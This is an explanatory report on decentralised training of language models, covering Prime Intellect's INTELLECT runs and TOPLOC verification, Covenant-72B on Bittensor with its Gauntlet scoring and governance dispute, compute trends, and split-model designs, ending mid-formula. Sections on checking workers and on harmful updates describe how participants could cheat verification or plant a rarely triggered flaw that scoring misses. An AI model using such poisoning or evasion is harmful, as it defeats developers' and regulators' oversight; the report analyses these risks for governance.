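A model trained on text can improve through reinforcement learning. The developer gives it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and lets it make many attempts. Training then changes the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Making the attempts only requires running the model, and no attempt depends on another, so scattered machines can do this work without communicating with one another.

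Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this division of labour to train a model with 32 billion weights. They started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published, and ran several experiments over two weeks. Outside machines, called workers, made the attempts, and a trusted cluster updated the weights. One step went as follows:

1. The training cluster sends a new version of the weights to relay servers, and the workers download it from there. At 62 gigabytes, this took 14 minutes on average.
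2. A worker asks which training step still needs attempts and receives problems for it. The whole step needs 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all.
3. A program on the worker's machine scores each attempt. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1, and so does code that passes every test. Anything else earns 0. The model also loses points for missing a requested length.
4. The worker uploads the attempts and scores with a short proof of its work, and validators run by the company check a random selection.
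5. The training cluster compares the 16 attempts at each problem and updates the weights in eight smaller steps.

The comparison in step 5 determines what the model learns. Leaving aside the length penalty, the advantage of an attempt is, in its simplest form, its score minus the average score for that problem:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/16) Σⱼ rⱼ

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The company discarded such groups and asked the workers for more. This increased the work it could give to outsiders, and in total the workers did about four times as much computation as the training cluster.

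Larger models tended to collapse under this training, and the team traced much of the trouble to the formula that limits each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the weights being trained, divided by its probability at the start of the step. The revised formula asks training to increase

min( min(ρ, δ) · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits, ε is 0.2 and δ is 4. For a successful attempt, there is no gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20 per cent in one step. For a failed attempt the usual formula has no such ceiling, and if ρ reached a hundred, a single token could cause an enormous update. The cap δ prevents this. Training became much more stable, although the team still saw signs of instability in its largest models.

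The method suits slow links because a correct solution is still useful for training even if a slightly outdated copy of the model wrote it. In INTELLECT-2 the copy was two steps old. In the team's earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, scores rose as quickly with a delay of four steps as with no delay.

The team chose a delay of two steps because of how long each stage took. In the main experiment, distributing the weights took 14 minutes and collecting enough checked attempts took another 29, so a batch was ready 43 minutes after the cluster released a new version. The cluster needed about 21 minutes for a step, so two steps filled 42 minutes and its chips hardly ever waited. A slow worker delivered fewer attempts but did not hold up the others. Running a model also takes much less memory than training it, so consumer graphics cards can do it. According to Epoch AI, more than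 800 machines contributed.

### Checking a stranger's work

A worker that receives credit for each batch has reasons to cheat. It could run a smaller model to save money, cut its answers short, or pick problems it has already solved. Strict cryptographic proofs of the computation exist but are far too slow. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculate that one such method would take about 23 days to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had written a 2,000-token answer, and another 18 days to check the proof.

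Their own method, TOPLOC, is a statistical fingerprint. Just before a language model picks its next token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on the weights and on all the text so far. The worker and the validator proceed like this:

1. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state, v₁ to v₁₂₈, and their positions in the list, i₁ to i₁₂₈.
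2. It looks for a number m such that all the positions leave different remainders when divided by m.
3. It finds the polynomial P that passes through these points, so that P(iⱼ mod m) = vⱼ for each j. The proof consists of m and the 128 coefficients of P, 258 bytes in all. The full hidden states for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-weight model would take 262,000 bytes.
4. The validator, which has its own copy of the weights, runs the finished text through the model in one pass. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the model doesn't have to produce the tokens one by one.
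5. It picks out the 128 largest numbers again and compares them with the values of P at those positions.

The values never match perfectly because different chips round their results differently. These differences affect large numbers least, so the method uses those. A computer stores each number as its leading digits and an exponent, the power of two that scales them. TOPLOC rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits are too far apart where the exponents agree.

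Ong and colleagues, all but one of whom worked for Prime Intellect, tested the method on models with 8 to 70 billion weights. With honest work, at most 28 exponents disagreed, even when the worker and the validator used different chips or software. At least 125 disagreed when the worker used the wrong model, and at least 67 when the testers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as a short one to always praise tacos. The method also caught workers who used 16-bit numbers where they had promised 32-bit ones. It accepted all the honest work in these tests and rejected all the rest. But the team had set the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so these results are not an independent estimate of the error rate.

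The paper also lists cheats that the method may miss. The margin for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculation is small, and slight fine-tuning or minor changes to a prompt are hard to detect. Consecutive versions of the model in INTELLECT-2 differed only slightly, so a worker that used an older copy than it should have might well have passed, though the run tolerated old copies anyway. A worker could also generate the text with a model that needs less compute and use the right model only to produce the proof.

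For INTELLECT-2 the company therefore added further checks. If a smaller model had written an answer, the larger model would give many of its tokens very low probabilities, so validators looked for this pattern. Each answer also had to reach the maximum length or end where the model's probability of stopping was above 10 per cent. A formula determined which problems each worker received from its address, the training step and the number of its earlier submissions, and validators could repeat the calculation. If a file failed, the system expelled and penalised the worker.

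Random selection leaves some cheating undetected. If validators checked one file in ten, a worker who cheated in 20 files would have a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping detection, and one who cheated only once would have a 90 per cent chance. The threat of expulsion deters workers who want to earn credit over time, but it is less effective against a saboteur who needs to submit only a few bad files.

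A larger gap is that workers compute the scores themselves, according to Prime Intellect's launch post of April 2025. The published checks only require a reported score to lie within permitted bounds, so a worker could report a 1 for a wrong answer without failing them. Unless the validators also rescored the answers, a worker could run the right model on the right problem, pass TOPLOC, and still reward the model for wrong answers.

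TOPLOC gives the company good evidence that a stranger ran the agreed model on the agreed prompt, but it gives the public no assurance about the company. A validator would approve honest attempts to design a weapon as readily as honest attempts to solve a geometry problem, because the proof doesn't cover whether the tasks are acceptable, where the training data came from or whether the finished model is safe. Prime Intellect published the tasks, so outsiders can judge them, but the method would work just as well with secret ones.

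### Whether INTELLECT-2 improved on its base model

The company's own tests show at most a slight gain. The first two rows are mathematics competitions:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

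The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem. Kryś and colleagues cite an independent comparison of reasoning models (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They say it is unclear whether the cause was the decentralised procedure or a general weakness of this kind of training.

Jaghouar and colleagues concede that large gains were hard to get because Alibaba had already put QwQ-32B through extensive reinforcement learning. The model solved more of its training problems as the run went on, but it did not learn to keep to a requested length, the run's second goal. The experiment with the 1.5-billion-weight model suggests that the delay did little harm. Only a run of the full model in one data centre could settle whether the same was true at full size, and the team did not report one. INTELLECT-2 is therefore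 good evidence that hundreds of outside machines can supply a training run, though it offers only limited evidence that the result was worth having.

### INTELLECT-3 and a return to one cluster

The company trained its next model without outside machines. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started from a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that has 106 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for any one token. They trained it for two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips linked by a fast data-centre network. It scored 90.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, far above INTELLECT-2, but it had a different base model and used much more computation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the merits of centralised training.

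The team kept asynchronous reinforcement learning because it also avoids idle chips within a single cluster. Some chips generated answers while others trained the model. When new weights arrived, the generating chips loaded them and continued mid-answer, so a single answer could come from several versions of the model. Senghaas and colleagues say the design also extends to several clusters, so an inspector who finds this software can't tell from it whether a run is spread across clusters.

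Outsiders could still contribute through Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, an online library of tasks and the programs that score them. Writing a scoring program gives a contributor more influence over a model than lending a chip, because the program defines what counts as success. However, INTELLECT-3's training tasks came from environments that the company had built itself, largely from public datasets, and it could choose which to use. The company says in its release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, that it published these tasks along with the weights and software.

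By June 2026, Prime Intellect's blog listed no further INTELLECT model. The last listed project to pool outside computing power was SYNTHETIC-2, in summer 2025, when contributors generated four million worked solutions for use as training data. In 2026 the company launched Lab, a platform where customers train their own models, and joined a coalition around Nvidia's open Nemotron models. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes the company's business as a cloud service for customising existing models. The company's recent projects have relied less on pooled computing power, though this doesn't show that pooling can't work.

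### Who controls these runs

Admission to INTELLECT-2 depended on Prime Intellect's own servers, although the company calls the workers "permissionless". A contributor installed the software, which checked the hardware and sent its details to the company's directory. The machine then waited for a signed invitation from a central program, the orchestrator. The relay servers delivered weights only to machines on the active list, so the company could cut off a worker at once. In INTELLECT-1, all servers were in one private network, and whoever administers such a network can lock a machine out.

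In INTELLECT-1, participants averaged their updates directly, under rules in the company's software. In INTELLECT-2, workers sent only text and scores, so they had no updates to merge, and the company's cluster made every change to the weights. A worker could influence the model only through its attempts, which the company could discard.

Each INTELLECT-1 server held the full model weights, and each INTELLECT-2 worker downloaded a fresh copy at every step. Sharing the weights was not a problem for the company because it planned to publish both models. A company that wanted to keep its model secret could not use the same design, because it would be giving the model to hundreds of strangers.

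INTELLECT-2 was also easier to stop than INTELLECT-1. The workers supplied about four fifths of the computation, but if the training cluster had shut down, they would have received no new version of the model and their attempts would have gone unused. A government with power over that cluster could therefore have ended the run, whereas closing a single site does not end a run under Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. Stopping INTELLECT-1 would have required shutting down many of its servers at once. In either case, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips could have started again elsewhere using the company's open software.

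An inspector who looked only at the training cluster would have missed most of the computation, and the rest would have been hard to find from outside. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged data only once every 38 minutes and that a developer could vary the interval to disguise the pattern. The company's records would have been more useful. For INTELLECT-2, a public-ledger system recorded each worker's contributions under a cryptographic address, and the company's directory held the worker's internet address and hardware details. A regulator could ask for both sets of records, although neither necessarily reveals a contributor's name.

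As in Google's case, the company is the obvious party to hold legally responsible, though a flaw in INTELLECT-2 might come from Alibaba's original model. Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that they intended to replace the orchestrator and directory with a peer-to-peer system. The company would then no longer have controlled admission, but its training cluster would still have made every change to the weights, and a regulator would still have known whom to contact.

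## An open network of strangers: Covenant-72B and its dispute with Bittensor

To train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, the start-up Covenant AI gave up the power Prime Intellect had to turn contributors away, and accepted work from anyone who registered on Bittensor, a blockchain network. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, and Bittensor uses one to record work on AI projects and pay for it in a digital token, TAO. In *Covenant-72B*, which appeared in March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues call the project the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. In April, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder declared that one man controlled the network.

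### How the run worked

Nobody vetted the participants, whom the project calls peers, but the price of the hardware kept most people out. Each peer had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Most of the machines were probably in data centres, since few homes contain a server with eight B200s. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, nevertheless describes the peers as anonymous miners on home internet connections.

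On average, 24.4 peers sent updates each round, and the project merged 16.9 of those updates. It could merge at most 20 per round. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. The number may be higher because the team counted registrations, which can change hands.

The peers trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (FLOP), eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 needed. The batch sizes in the paper imply about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, roughly 80 days in total.

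The training method, SparseLoCo, is a variant of DiLoCo in which each site sends only a small part of its update. One round goes like this:

1. Peer r takes 30 local steps from the shared weights θ and computes its update: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
2. It adds most of what it left unsent in earlier rounds, which it has kept in a store eᵣ: aᵣ = 0.95 eᵣ + Δᵣ.
3. It cuts aᵣ into chunks of 4,096 numbers, picks the 64 largest in each chunk (ignoring plus and minus signs) and rounds them to 2 bits. It sends the result, Δ̂ᵣ.
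4. It keeps the remainder for later: eᵣ ← aᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ.
5. Every peer downloads the R updates chosen for the round and applies their average: θ ← θ − α × (1/R) Σᵣ Δ̂ᵣ, where α is the size of the outer step.

Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the chunk. The 64 numbers sent from each chunk therefore take 64 × 14 = 896 bits, whereas sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072. This is the 146-fold compression that the paper reports. Because the peers also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, each sends about 4,400 times less data than it would under ordinary data parallelism with 32-bit numbers.

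Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time. They give the connection speeds as at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which is too slow for that communication time. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The real connections were probably several times faster, or the paper gives the wrong unit. The discrepancy matters for judging whether a household connection would be fast enough.

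### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and with two models of similar size that their developers had trained in ordinary data centres, K2 from the LLM360 project and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They gave the models no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's score on MMLU is lower here than in its own report:

| Test (per cent correct) | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
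|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained with about 1.75 times as much computation. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant paper, and Covenant AI could use better datasets because developers had since learned to select better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

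Covenant-72B was far from competitive when it came out. After fine-tuning, it solved 26.3 per cent of the problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba model that Prime Intellect had used a year earlier, has fewer than half as many weights but solved over three quarters of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a harder test. Part of the gap comes from Covenant AI's decision to leave step-by-step reasoning examples out of the fine-tuning. The results are still good evidence that strangers can train a large model together without ruining it.

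### How Gauntlet scores and pays peers

If anyone can send an update, someone will send a bad one, and if the network pays for updates, someone will try to get paid without doing the work. Covenant AI dealt with both problems through a program called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced it with a test on a model of 1.2 billion weights. The program runs on a validator, a computer that scores the updates and decides which ones count:

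1. The software assigns each peer its own portion of the training text. The peer trains on it and uploads its update to an online storage folder within a short time window.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many peers. It looks at whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a small sample of the peer's weights matches its own copy of the model. A peer that fails loses a quarter of its reliability score, μ.
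3. A few randomly chosen peers go through a full test. The validator measures the model's loss L on a random sample of text D, applies the peer's update Δ at reduced strength β, and measures again: LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D). A positive score means that the update made the model better at predicting the text.
4. The validator repeats the test on the text it had assigned to that peer. Someone who really trained on this text should improve the model more there than on other text. If so, μ goes up, and if not, it goes down.
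5. Loss scores jump around too much from round to round to be compared directly. The validator therefore only looks at how the tested peers rank against each other, and updates a long-term rating for each, much as a games league rates its players.
6. It multiplies the rating by μ and lists the peers with the best results. All peers then merge the updates on this list and ignore the rest. A peer that merges different ones drifts away from the validator's copy and loses points.
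7. The validator posts the scores on the blockchain, and Bittensor pays the peers in tokens.

In the 2025 version, a peer's payment rose with the square of how far its score was above the lowest in the network, so a peer twice as far above the lowest score as another earned four times as much. The team wanted to encourage people with ten chips to send one good update instead of ten weak ones.

Unlike Prime Intellect's TOPLOC, Gauntlet doesn't check whether a peer ran an agreed computation. It tests only whether the peer's update helped, so peers may change their settings or train on additional text, and they are rewarded with payments if this works. In the 2025 test, the model at first learned faster than a comparison model trained on a fixed amount of text, and the team suspects that peers had processed more text than required. The team could only estimate that peers processed 100 to 200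 billion tokens in total. An overseer could therefore have learned how much computation went into the model only to within a factor of two, and nobody could have supplied a full list of the training text.

### Harmful and careless updates

Gauntlet works best against laziness and faults. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice as much text soon rose in the ratings, and one that was three rounds behind fell. Peers who copy someone else's update can be detected because the copied update doesn't improve the model more on their assigned text than on other text. An enormous update could wreck the model in a single round, before the validator could lower the sender's score. In Covenant-72B the software therefore scaled each update relative to the median size, so that no peer could dominate the average.

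An update can pass all these checks and still do harm. The loss score measures how well the model predicts a small sample of ordinary text. A saboteur might send an update that improves those predictions but also gives the model a flaw that ordinary text rarely triggers, such as a bias on one subject or a bad response to a rare phrase. This flaw would barely affect the score. Lidin and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scoring does not detect.

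Carelessness may be the more common problem. A peer who adds text to earn more tokens could include private records or pirated books, and Gauntlet would reward this as long as the model's predictions improved. Validators also run the full test on only some of the updates. In the 2025 run, they could test five peers a round. At that rate, an update from one of Covenant-72B's 24 active peers would have about a one in five chance of being tested before the merge.

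An attacker would face obstacles too. One peer's update made up about a seventeenth of the average, and later training could overwrite its effect. The attacker would also have to score well enough to stay on the list, which takes expensive chips. But someone with enough chips could register several peers and gain a larger share of the average. How often such an attack would succeed on a model this large is unknown.

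Stricter proof of work would not solve the problem. *PoGO* (2025) proposes replacing Bittensor's reliance on agreement among peers with cryptographic evidence that training took place but, as with TOPLOC, the proof wouldn't show whether the text was harmless. Someone has to examine the finished model, which Covenant AI could do because it did the last fine-tuning itself, outside the network. Cloud storage also time-stamps every upload, so if someone kept the files, investigators could trace a suspicious update to a registration, though not necessarily to a person.

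### The break with Bittensor

Bittensor is divided into projects called subnets, each with its own token. Covenant AI ran three of them and trained its model on Subnet 3, known as Templar. The network continually creates new TAO and distributes it among the subnets. These payments, called emissions, were the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%*.

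On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports, he called it "a lie" that no single entity controlled Bittensor. He accused Jacob Steeves, who had co-founded the network and had written the 2025 Gauntlet paper with him, of keeping effective control over the three-person group that approves changes to the blockchain. He also accused Steeves of four actions against the company. Steeves replied the next day, in a post that The Block covered in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

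| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets. | He can't suspend emissions. He sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affects emissions in the same way as any other holder's sale. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels. | He stopped Dare for a while from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the power. |
| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority. | He wasn't sure what this meant. |
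| He put pressure on the team with large, visible token sales. | The sales were not large and came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. |

Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controlled the group of three. The German trade publication BTC-Echo noted in *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations.

On emissions, both men could be describing the same events. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that a subnet's share of new TAO depends largely on how much TAO holders have put into it. A large investor can therefore reduce a team's income by selling, without any special permission. The sales records alone can't show whether Steeves sold to punish Covenant AI.

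Covenant AI faced accusations of its own. BlockEden.xyz and *Teutonic Is Live*, an article in the pro-Bittensor outlet TAO Daily, both claim that the team dumped $10 million worth of tokens when it left Bittensor. TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours of the departure announcement. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* puts the losses of the three subnet tokens at 57 to 68 per cent.

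### What Bittensor's own documents show

The documents support part of Dare's general charge. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, permission to change the blockchain's software and rules, called "sudo", rests with the Triumvirate, a set of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. Token holders have no vote. Blockworks adds that two of the three keys are enough to pause or upgrade the blockchain. The key holders are employees of the foundation, which has not published their names. The Rao Foundation operates the computers that write the ledger, and Steeves works there as a core developer.

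Token holders' representatives appear to have once had more formal power. Under an older edition of Bittensor's *Governance*, last edited in December 2024, a proposal also needed a majority in a Senate drawn from the biggest validators. Developers have since removed the Senate from the software. Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* nevertheless describes openness and decentralisation as "immutably written into its code". A draft roadmap in Bittensor's developer documentation, however, calls the project "operationally centralized".

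A few people at one foundation can therefore change the network's rules. Steeves ran that foundation until February 2026, two months before the dispute. The documents do not show that he still directs the key holders, or that anyone used the keys against Covenant AI.

Bittensor has promised to share this power. In June 2026 Steeves published a roadmap to full decentralisation by about December 2027. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, two of the three Triumvirate members would still have to approve each proposal. Up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners could then block it, and if they did nothing, it would take effect within two days. The plan had not taken effect by its last update, in August 2026.

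Another reform would let investors take over a subnet if they commit enough tokens to it for long enough. This responds to the dispute, which showed that a team could build up a subnet and then abandon it. But TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* mentions that somebody with sudo permission must enable takeovers, so even this step towards decentralisation depends on the Triumvirate.

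### What became of the project

The break came too late to affect Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI had already published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. Dare said his team would continue elsewhere and soon announce new projects, but it does not appear to have released a successor by early October 2026.

Steeves took over Subnet 3 within days, renamed it Teutonic and announced a model with a trillion weights. BlockEden.xyz reported a schedule of roughly four weeks. At the usual 20 training tokens per weight, such a model needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in four weeks would take some 700 times the average computing speed of the Covenant-72B run. A design that uses only some of its weights for each token would need less, but the plan was still extremely ambitious.

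There is no sign that the run succeeded. Bittensor's supporters held a conference in Montreal at the end of September, where a far smaller training run was announced. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release about the event, describes a model with 8 billion weights that cost $6,500 to train.

### Five layers of control

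The dispute makes it easier to see that "who controls the run?" has several answers in an open network:

| Layer | Who held it | What the holder could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | Covenant AI | The model's design, its assigned text, the training schedule and the final fine-tuning |
| Validator | In the 2025 design, the validator with the most tokens at stake | Which updates count |
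| Storage | Cloudflare, an American internet company | Whether peers can exchange updates |
| Blockchain | Three keys of the Opentensor Foundation | The rules of the ledger, and whether it runs at all |
| Payments | Token holders, in proportion to their holdings | How much new TAO the subnet receives |

Covenant AI had no contract with its peers, but it directed their work throughout the run through its control of the training code. When fewer peers took part than it had expected, it held the learning rate (the size of the local steps) steady for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. When progress stalled later, it cut the outer step α from 1 to 0.65. Peers could alter their own software, but any who ignored the new settings risked diverging from the validator and losing income.

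The 2025 design concentrated power in one validator. Bittensor sets payments by combining several validators' scores, but only the validator whose backers had put the most tokens at risk published the list of updates to merge and the saved copies that newcomers start from. The 2025 paper presents this arrangement as a simplification that later versions could remove.

None of the people on these five layers decided who could join, and each peer had the complete weights on its own machine. A regulator looking for a responsible party would still have started with Covenant AI, which planned the run and published the model. It is less clear what validators and token holders would be responsible for. A court order to Cloudflare could have disrupted the exchange of updates, at least until the peers moved to another storage company, and the Triumvirate could have paused scoring and payments. Neither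 the order nor the pause would have deleted the copies that peers already had.

Psyche, a network built by the start-up Nous Research, distributes these powers differently. Its coordinator is a program on a blockchain, which assigns work and moves the run from one round to the next. According to Lidin and colleagues, only approved participants could join the run for its largest model, Consilience, which has 40 billion weights. Covenant AI, by contrast, opened admission but kept making decisions during the run. Calling either network "decentralised" tends to obscure the power that people kept. Even with Psyche, someone wrote the program and someone has to draw up the list of participants.

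An early version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. Lidin and colleagues describe its training run as ongoing, so the score is weak evidence of what Psyche can achieve.

### How far behind the largest runs

Internet training runs trail those of the leading companies mainly in computing power. In December 2025 the largest internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. But Epoch AI found that they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the leading companies' runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

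Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, and at that rate the gap stays the same. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that growth of 20 times a year will last.

Epoch AI doubts that the networks will catch up this decade because they may not gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 35 times the average speed of Covenant-72B's training run. At that rate, it could have supplied enough computation in 100 days to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum would buy an AI site of roughly a gigawatt, enough to train a leading model at the end of 2025. Epoch concluded that the networks could grow by a factor of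 30 to 3,000.

Both comparisons may be too favourable to the AI networks. Folding@home ran on volunteers' ordinary computers, which are too small for a method that requires every peer to hold the whole model. Bitcoin's miners bought machines because they expected to earn more than they spent. Contributors to Bittensor need the same confidence, but Subnet 3's token lost more than half its value when a single team left.

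In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026) claimed to have trained a larger model before Covenant AI did. It said the model had 107 billion weights and was trained in July 2025, using a technique it had developed with China Mobile. The number of weights isn't enough for outsiders to judge the achievement, because the computation also depends on how much text the model was trained on. It would have needed about 750 billion tokens to match the computation of Covenant-72B. The reported connections of one gigabit a second also don't show that the machines belonged to strangers. 0G Labs promised to retrain the model in public and publish the weights and test results, but until it does, the claim rests on the company's own account.

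### What open networks mean for the spread of capabilities

Kryś and colleagues list the spread of dangerous capabilities among the risks of decentralised training. An open network spreads a model more thoroughly than a leak from a company would, because every peer has a copy from the first day and nobody can recall it. Gauntlet also pays for better predictions whether the knowledge in the text is useful or dangerous.

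So far these networks have added little to what people can get elsewhere. Companies such as Alibaba already give away much more capable models, and someone who wanted a model for a harmful purpose would download one of those instead of recruiting dozens of strangers with B200 servers. The need for chips also limits anonymity, because peers can be anonymous to the network, but whoever sold or rented them eight B200s probably knows who they are.

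This would change if companies stopped publishing their best models, or if governments made them stop. An open network could then continue to train and release models up to the size it could afford. Epoch AI similarly concludes that such projects limit which models a government can regulate, at least if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. The limit will probably rise even if the networks never catch up with the companies, because better chips and training methods get more out of the same budget each year.

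How much this matters depends on when a model becomes dangerous. If serious harm requires the newest and largest models, networks that are years behind give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing weaknesses in software before an open model can exploit them. If a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 and better methods is enough, a network the size of Folding@home could produce one, and rules for the leading companies would not prevent it. In March 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Covenant AI has not proved him wrong, since Covenant-72B is not a leading model and its peers did not use ordinary computers. But it has shown that a group of strangers can train a model with about a fortieth of the computation used for GPT-4, which led the field in 2023.

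## Models held in parts: Pluralis and FlexOlmo

Every peer in Covenant-72B and every site in the runs by Google and Prime Intellect held a full copy of the weights. Two other designs divide the model. Pluralis Research, a start-up, gives each participant a few of the model's layers and claims that nobody can put the whole together. FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lets the owners of private datasets each train a module and withdraw it later.

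### Exchanging, training or holding part of a model

Researchers call a method partial if it limits what a site exchanges, trains or holds. Only limits on what a site holds affect who has the model.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) limits the exchange. Each site has a full copy and trains all of it, but the sites merge one fragment at a time, as they later did in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. While a merged fragment is on its way, the site trains for a few more steps. It then mixes the merged version θ̃ with its own newer weights:

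θ ← α θ + (1 − α) θ̃

If sites divide a model's 24 layers into eight groups and exchange one group at a time, the largest burst of traffic falls to an eighth, although the total stays the same. Dividing the weights also seems to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training broke down within 1,000 steps when sites kept training during an exchange without dividing the weights.

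*Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a method in which each site runs text through the full model but adjusts only a fixed slice of the largest blocks, plus some weights that all sites train. In a test on a model with 1.3 billion weights, using 32 chips that each acted as a separate site, the method needed 15 per cent less computation than Streaming DiLoCo to reach similar quality. The team estimates that it also needed up to 47 per cent less memory than training the full model, which would let devices with less than 16 gigabytes take part.

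Merging divides the summed changes to each weight i by m[i], the number of sites that trained it:

Δ[i] = (1/m[i]) Σₖ Δₖ[i]

If a model is split into four slices across 32 sites, eight sites train each slice. A saboteur at one site would therefore contribute 1/8 of the average for its slice, instead of the 1/32 it would contribute if every site trained the whole model. But investigators who traced a flaw to that slice would have only eight suspects.

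| Method | What a site exchanges | What it trains | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment at a time | All the weights | All the weights |
| Apple's method | Changes to the weights it trains | One slice and the common weights | All the weights |
| Pluralis | Compressed activations, and a small share of its layers' weights | Its own layers | Its own layers |
| FlexOlmo | Its finished module, once | Its own module | The public model and its own module |

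An operator who leaves a run that uses Streaming DiLoCo or Apple's method can still take the whole model along.

### How Pluralis divides a model

Two years before its latest run, Pluralis set out its aims in a blog post, *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), which called for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the big AI companies. Long pointed out that one layer of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 2 gigabytes, so a gaming card can hold part of a model far too large to fit on it whole. Pluralis therefore uses pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a few layers.

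The activations that sites pass to one another are large. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model in which each token has 5,120 activation values at the boundary between two groups of layers. For one text of 4,096 tokens, these values total 671 megabits, which would take over 3 seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second link. The delay would recur at every boundary, in both directions.

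Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, found a way to send up to 100 times less. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total. Ordinarily these additions can point in any direction in a space with 5,120 dimensions. The method confines them to a small subspace, which has about 51 dimensions in Pluralis-8B. Let the columns of the matrix U span this subspace, let X be the running total, and let P be the part of it that sender and receiver both know already. The sender then transmits only

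C = (X − P) U

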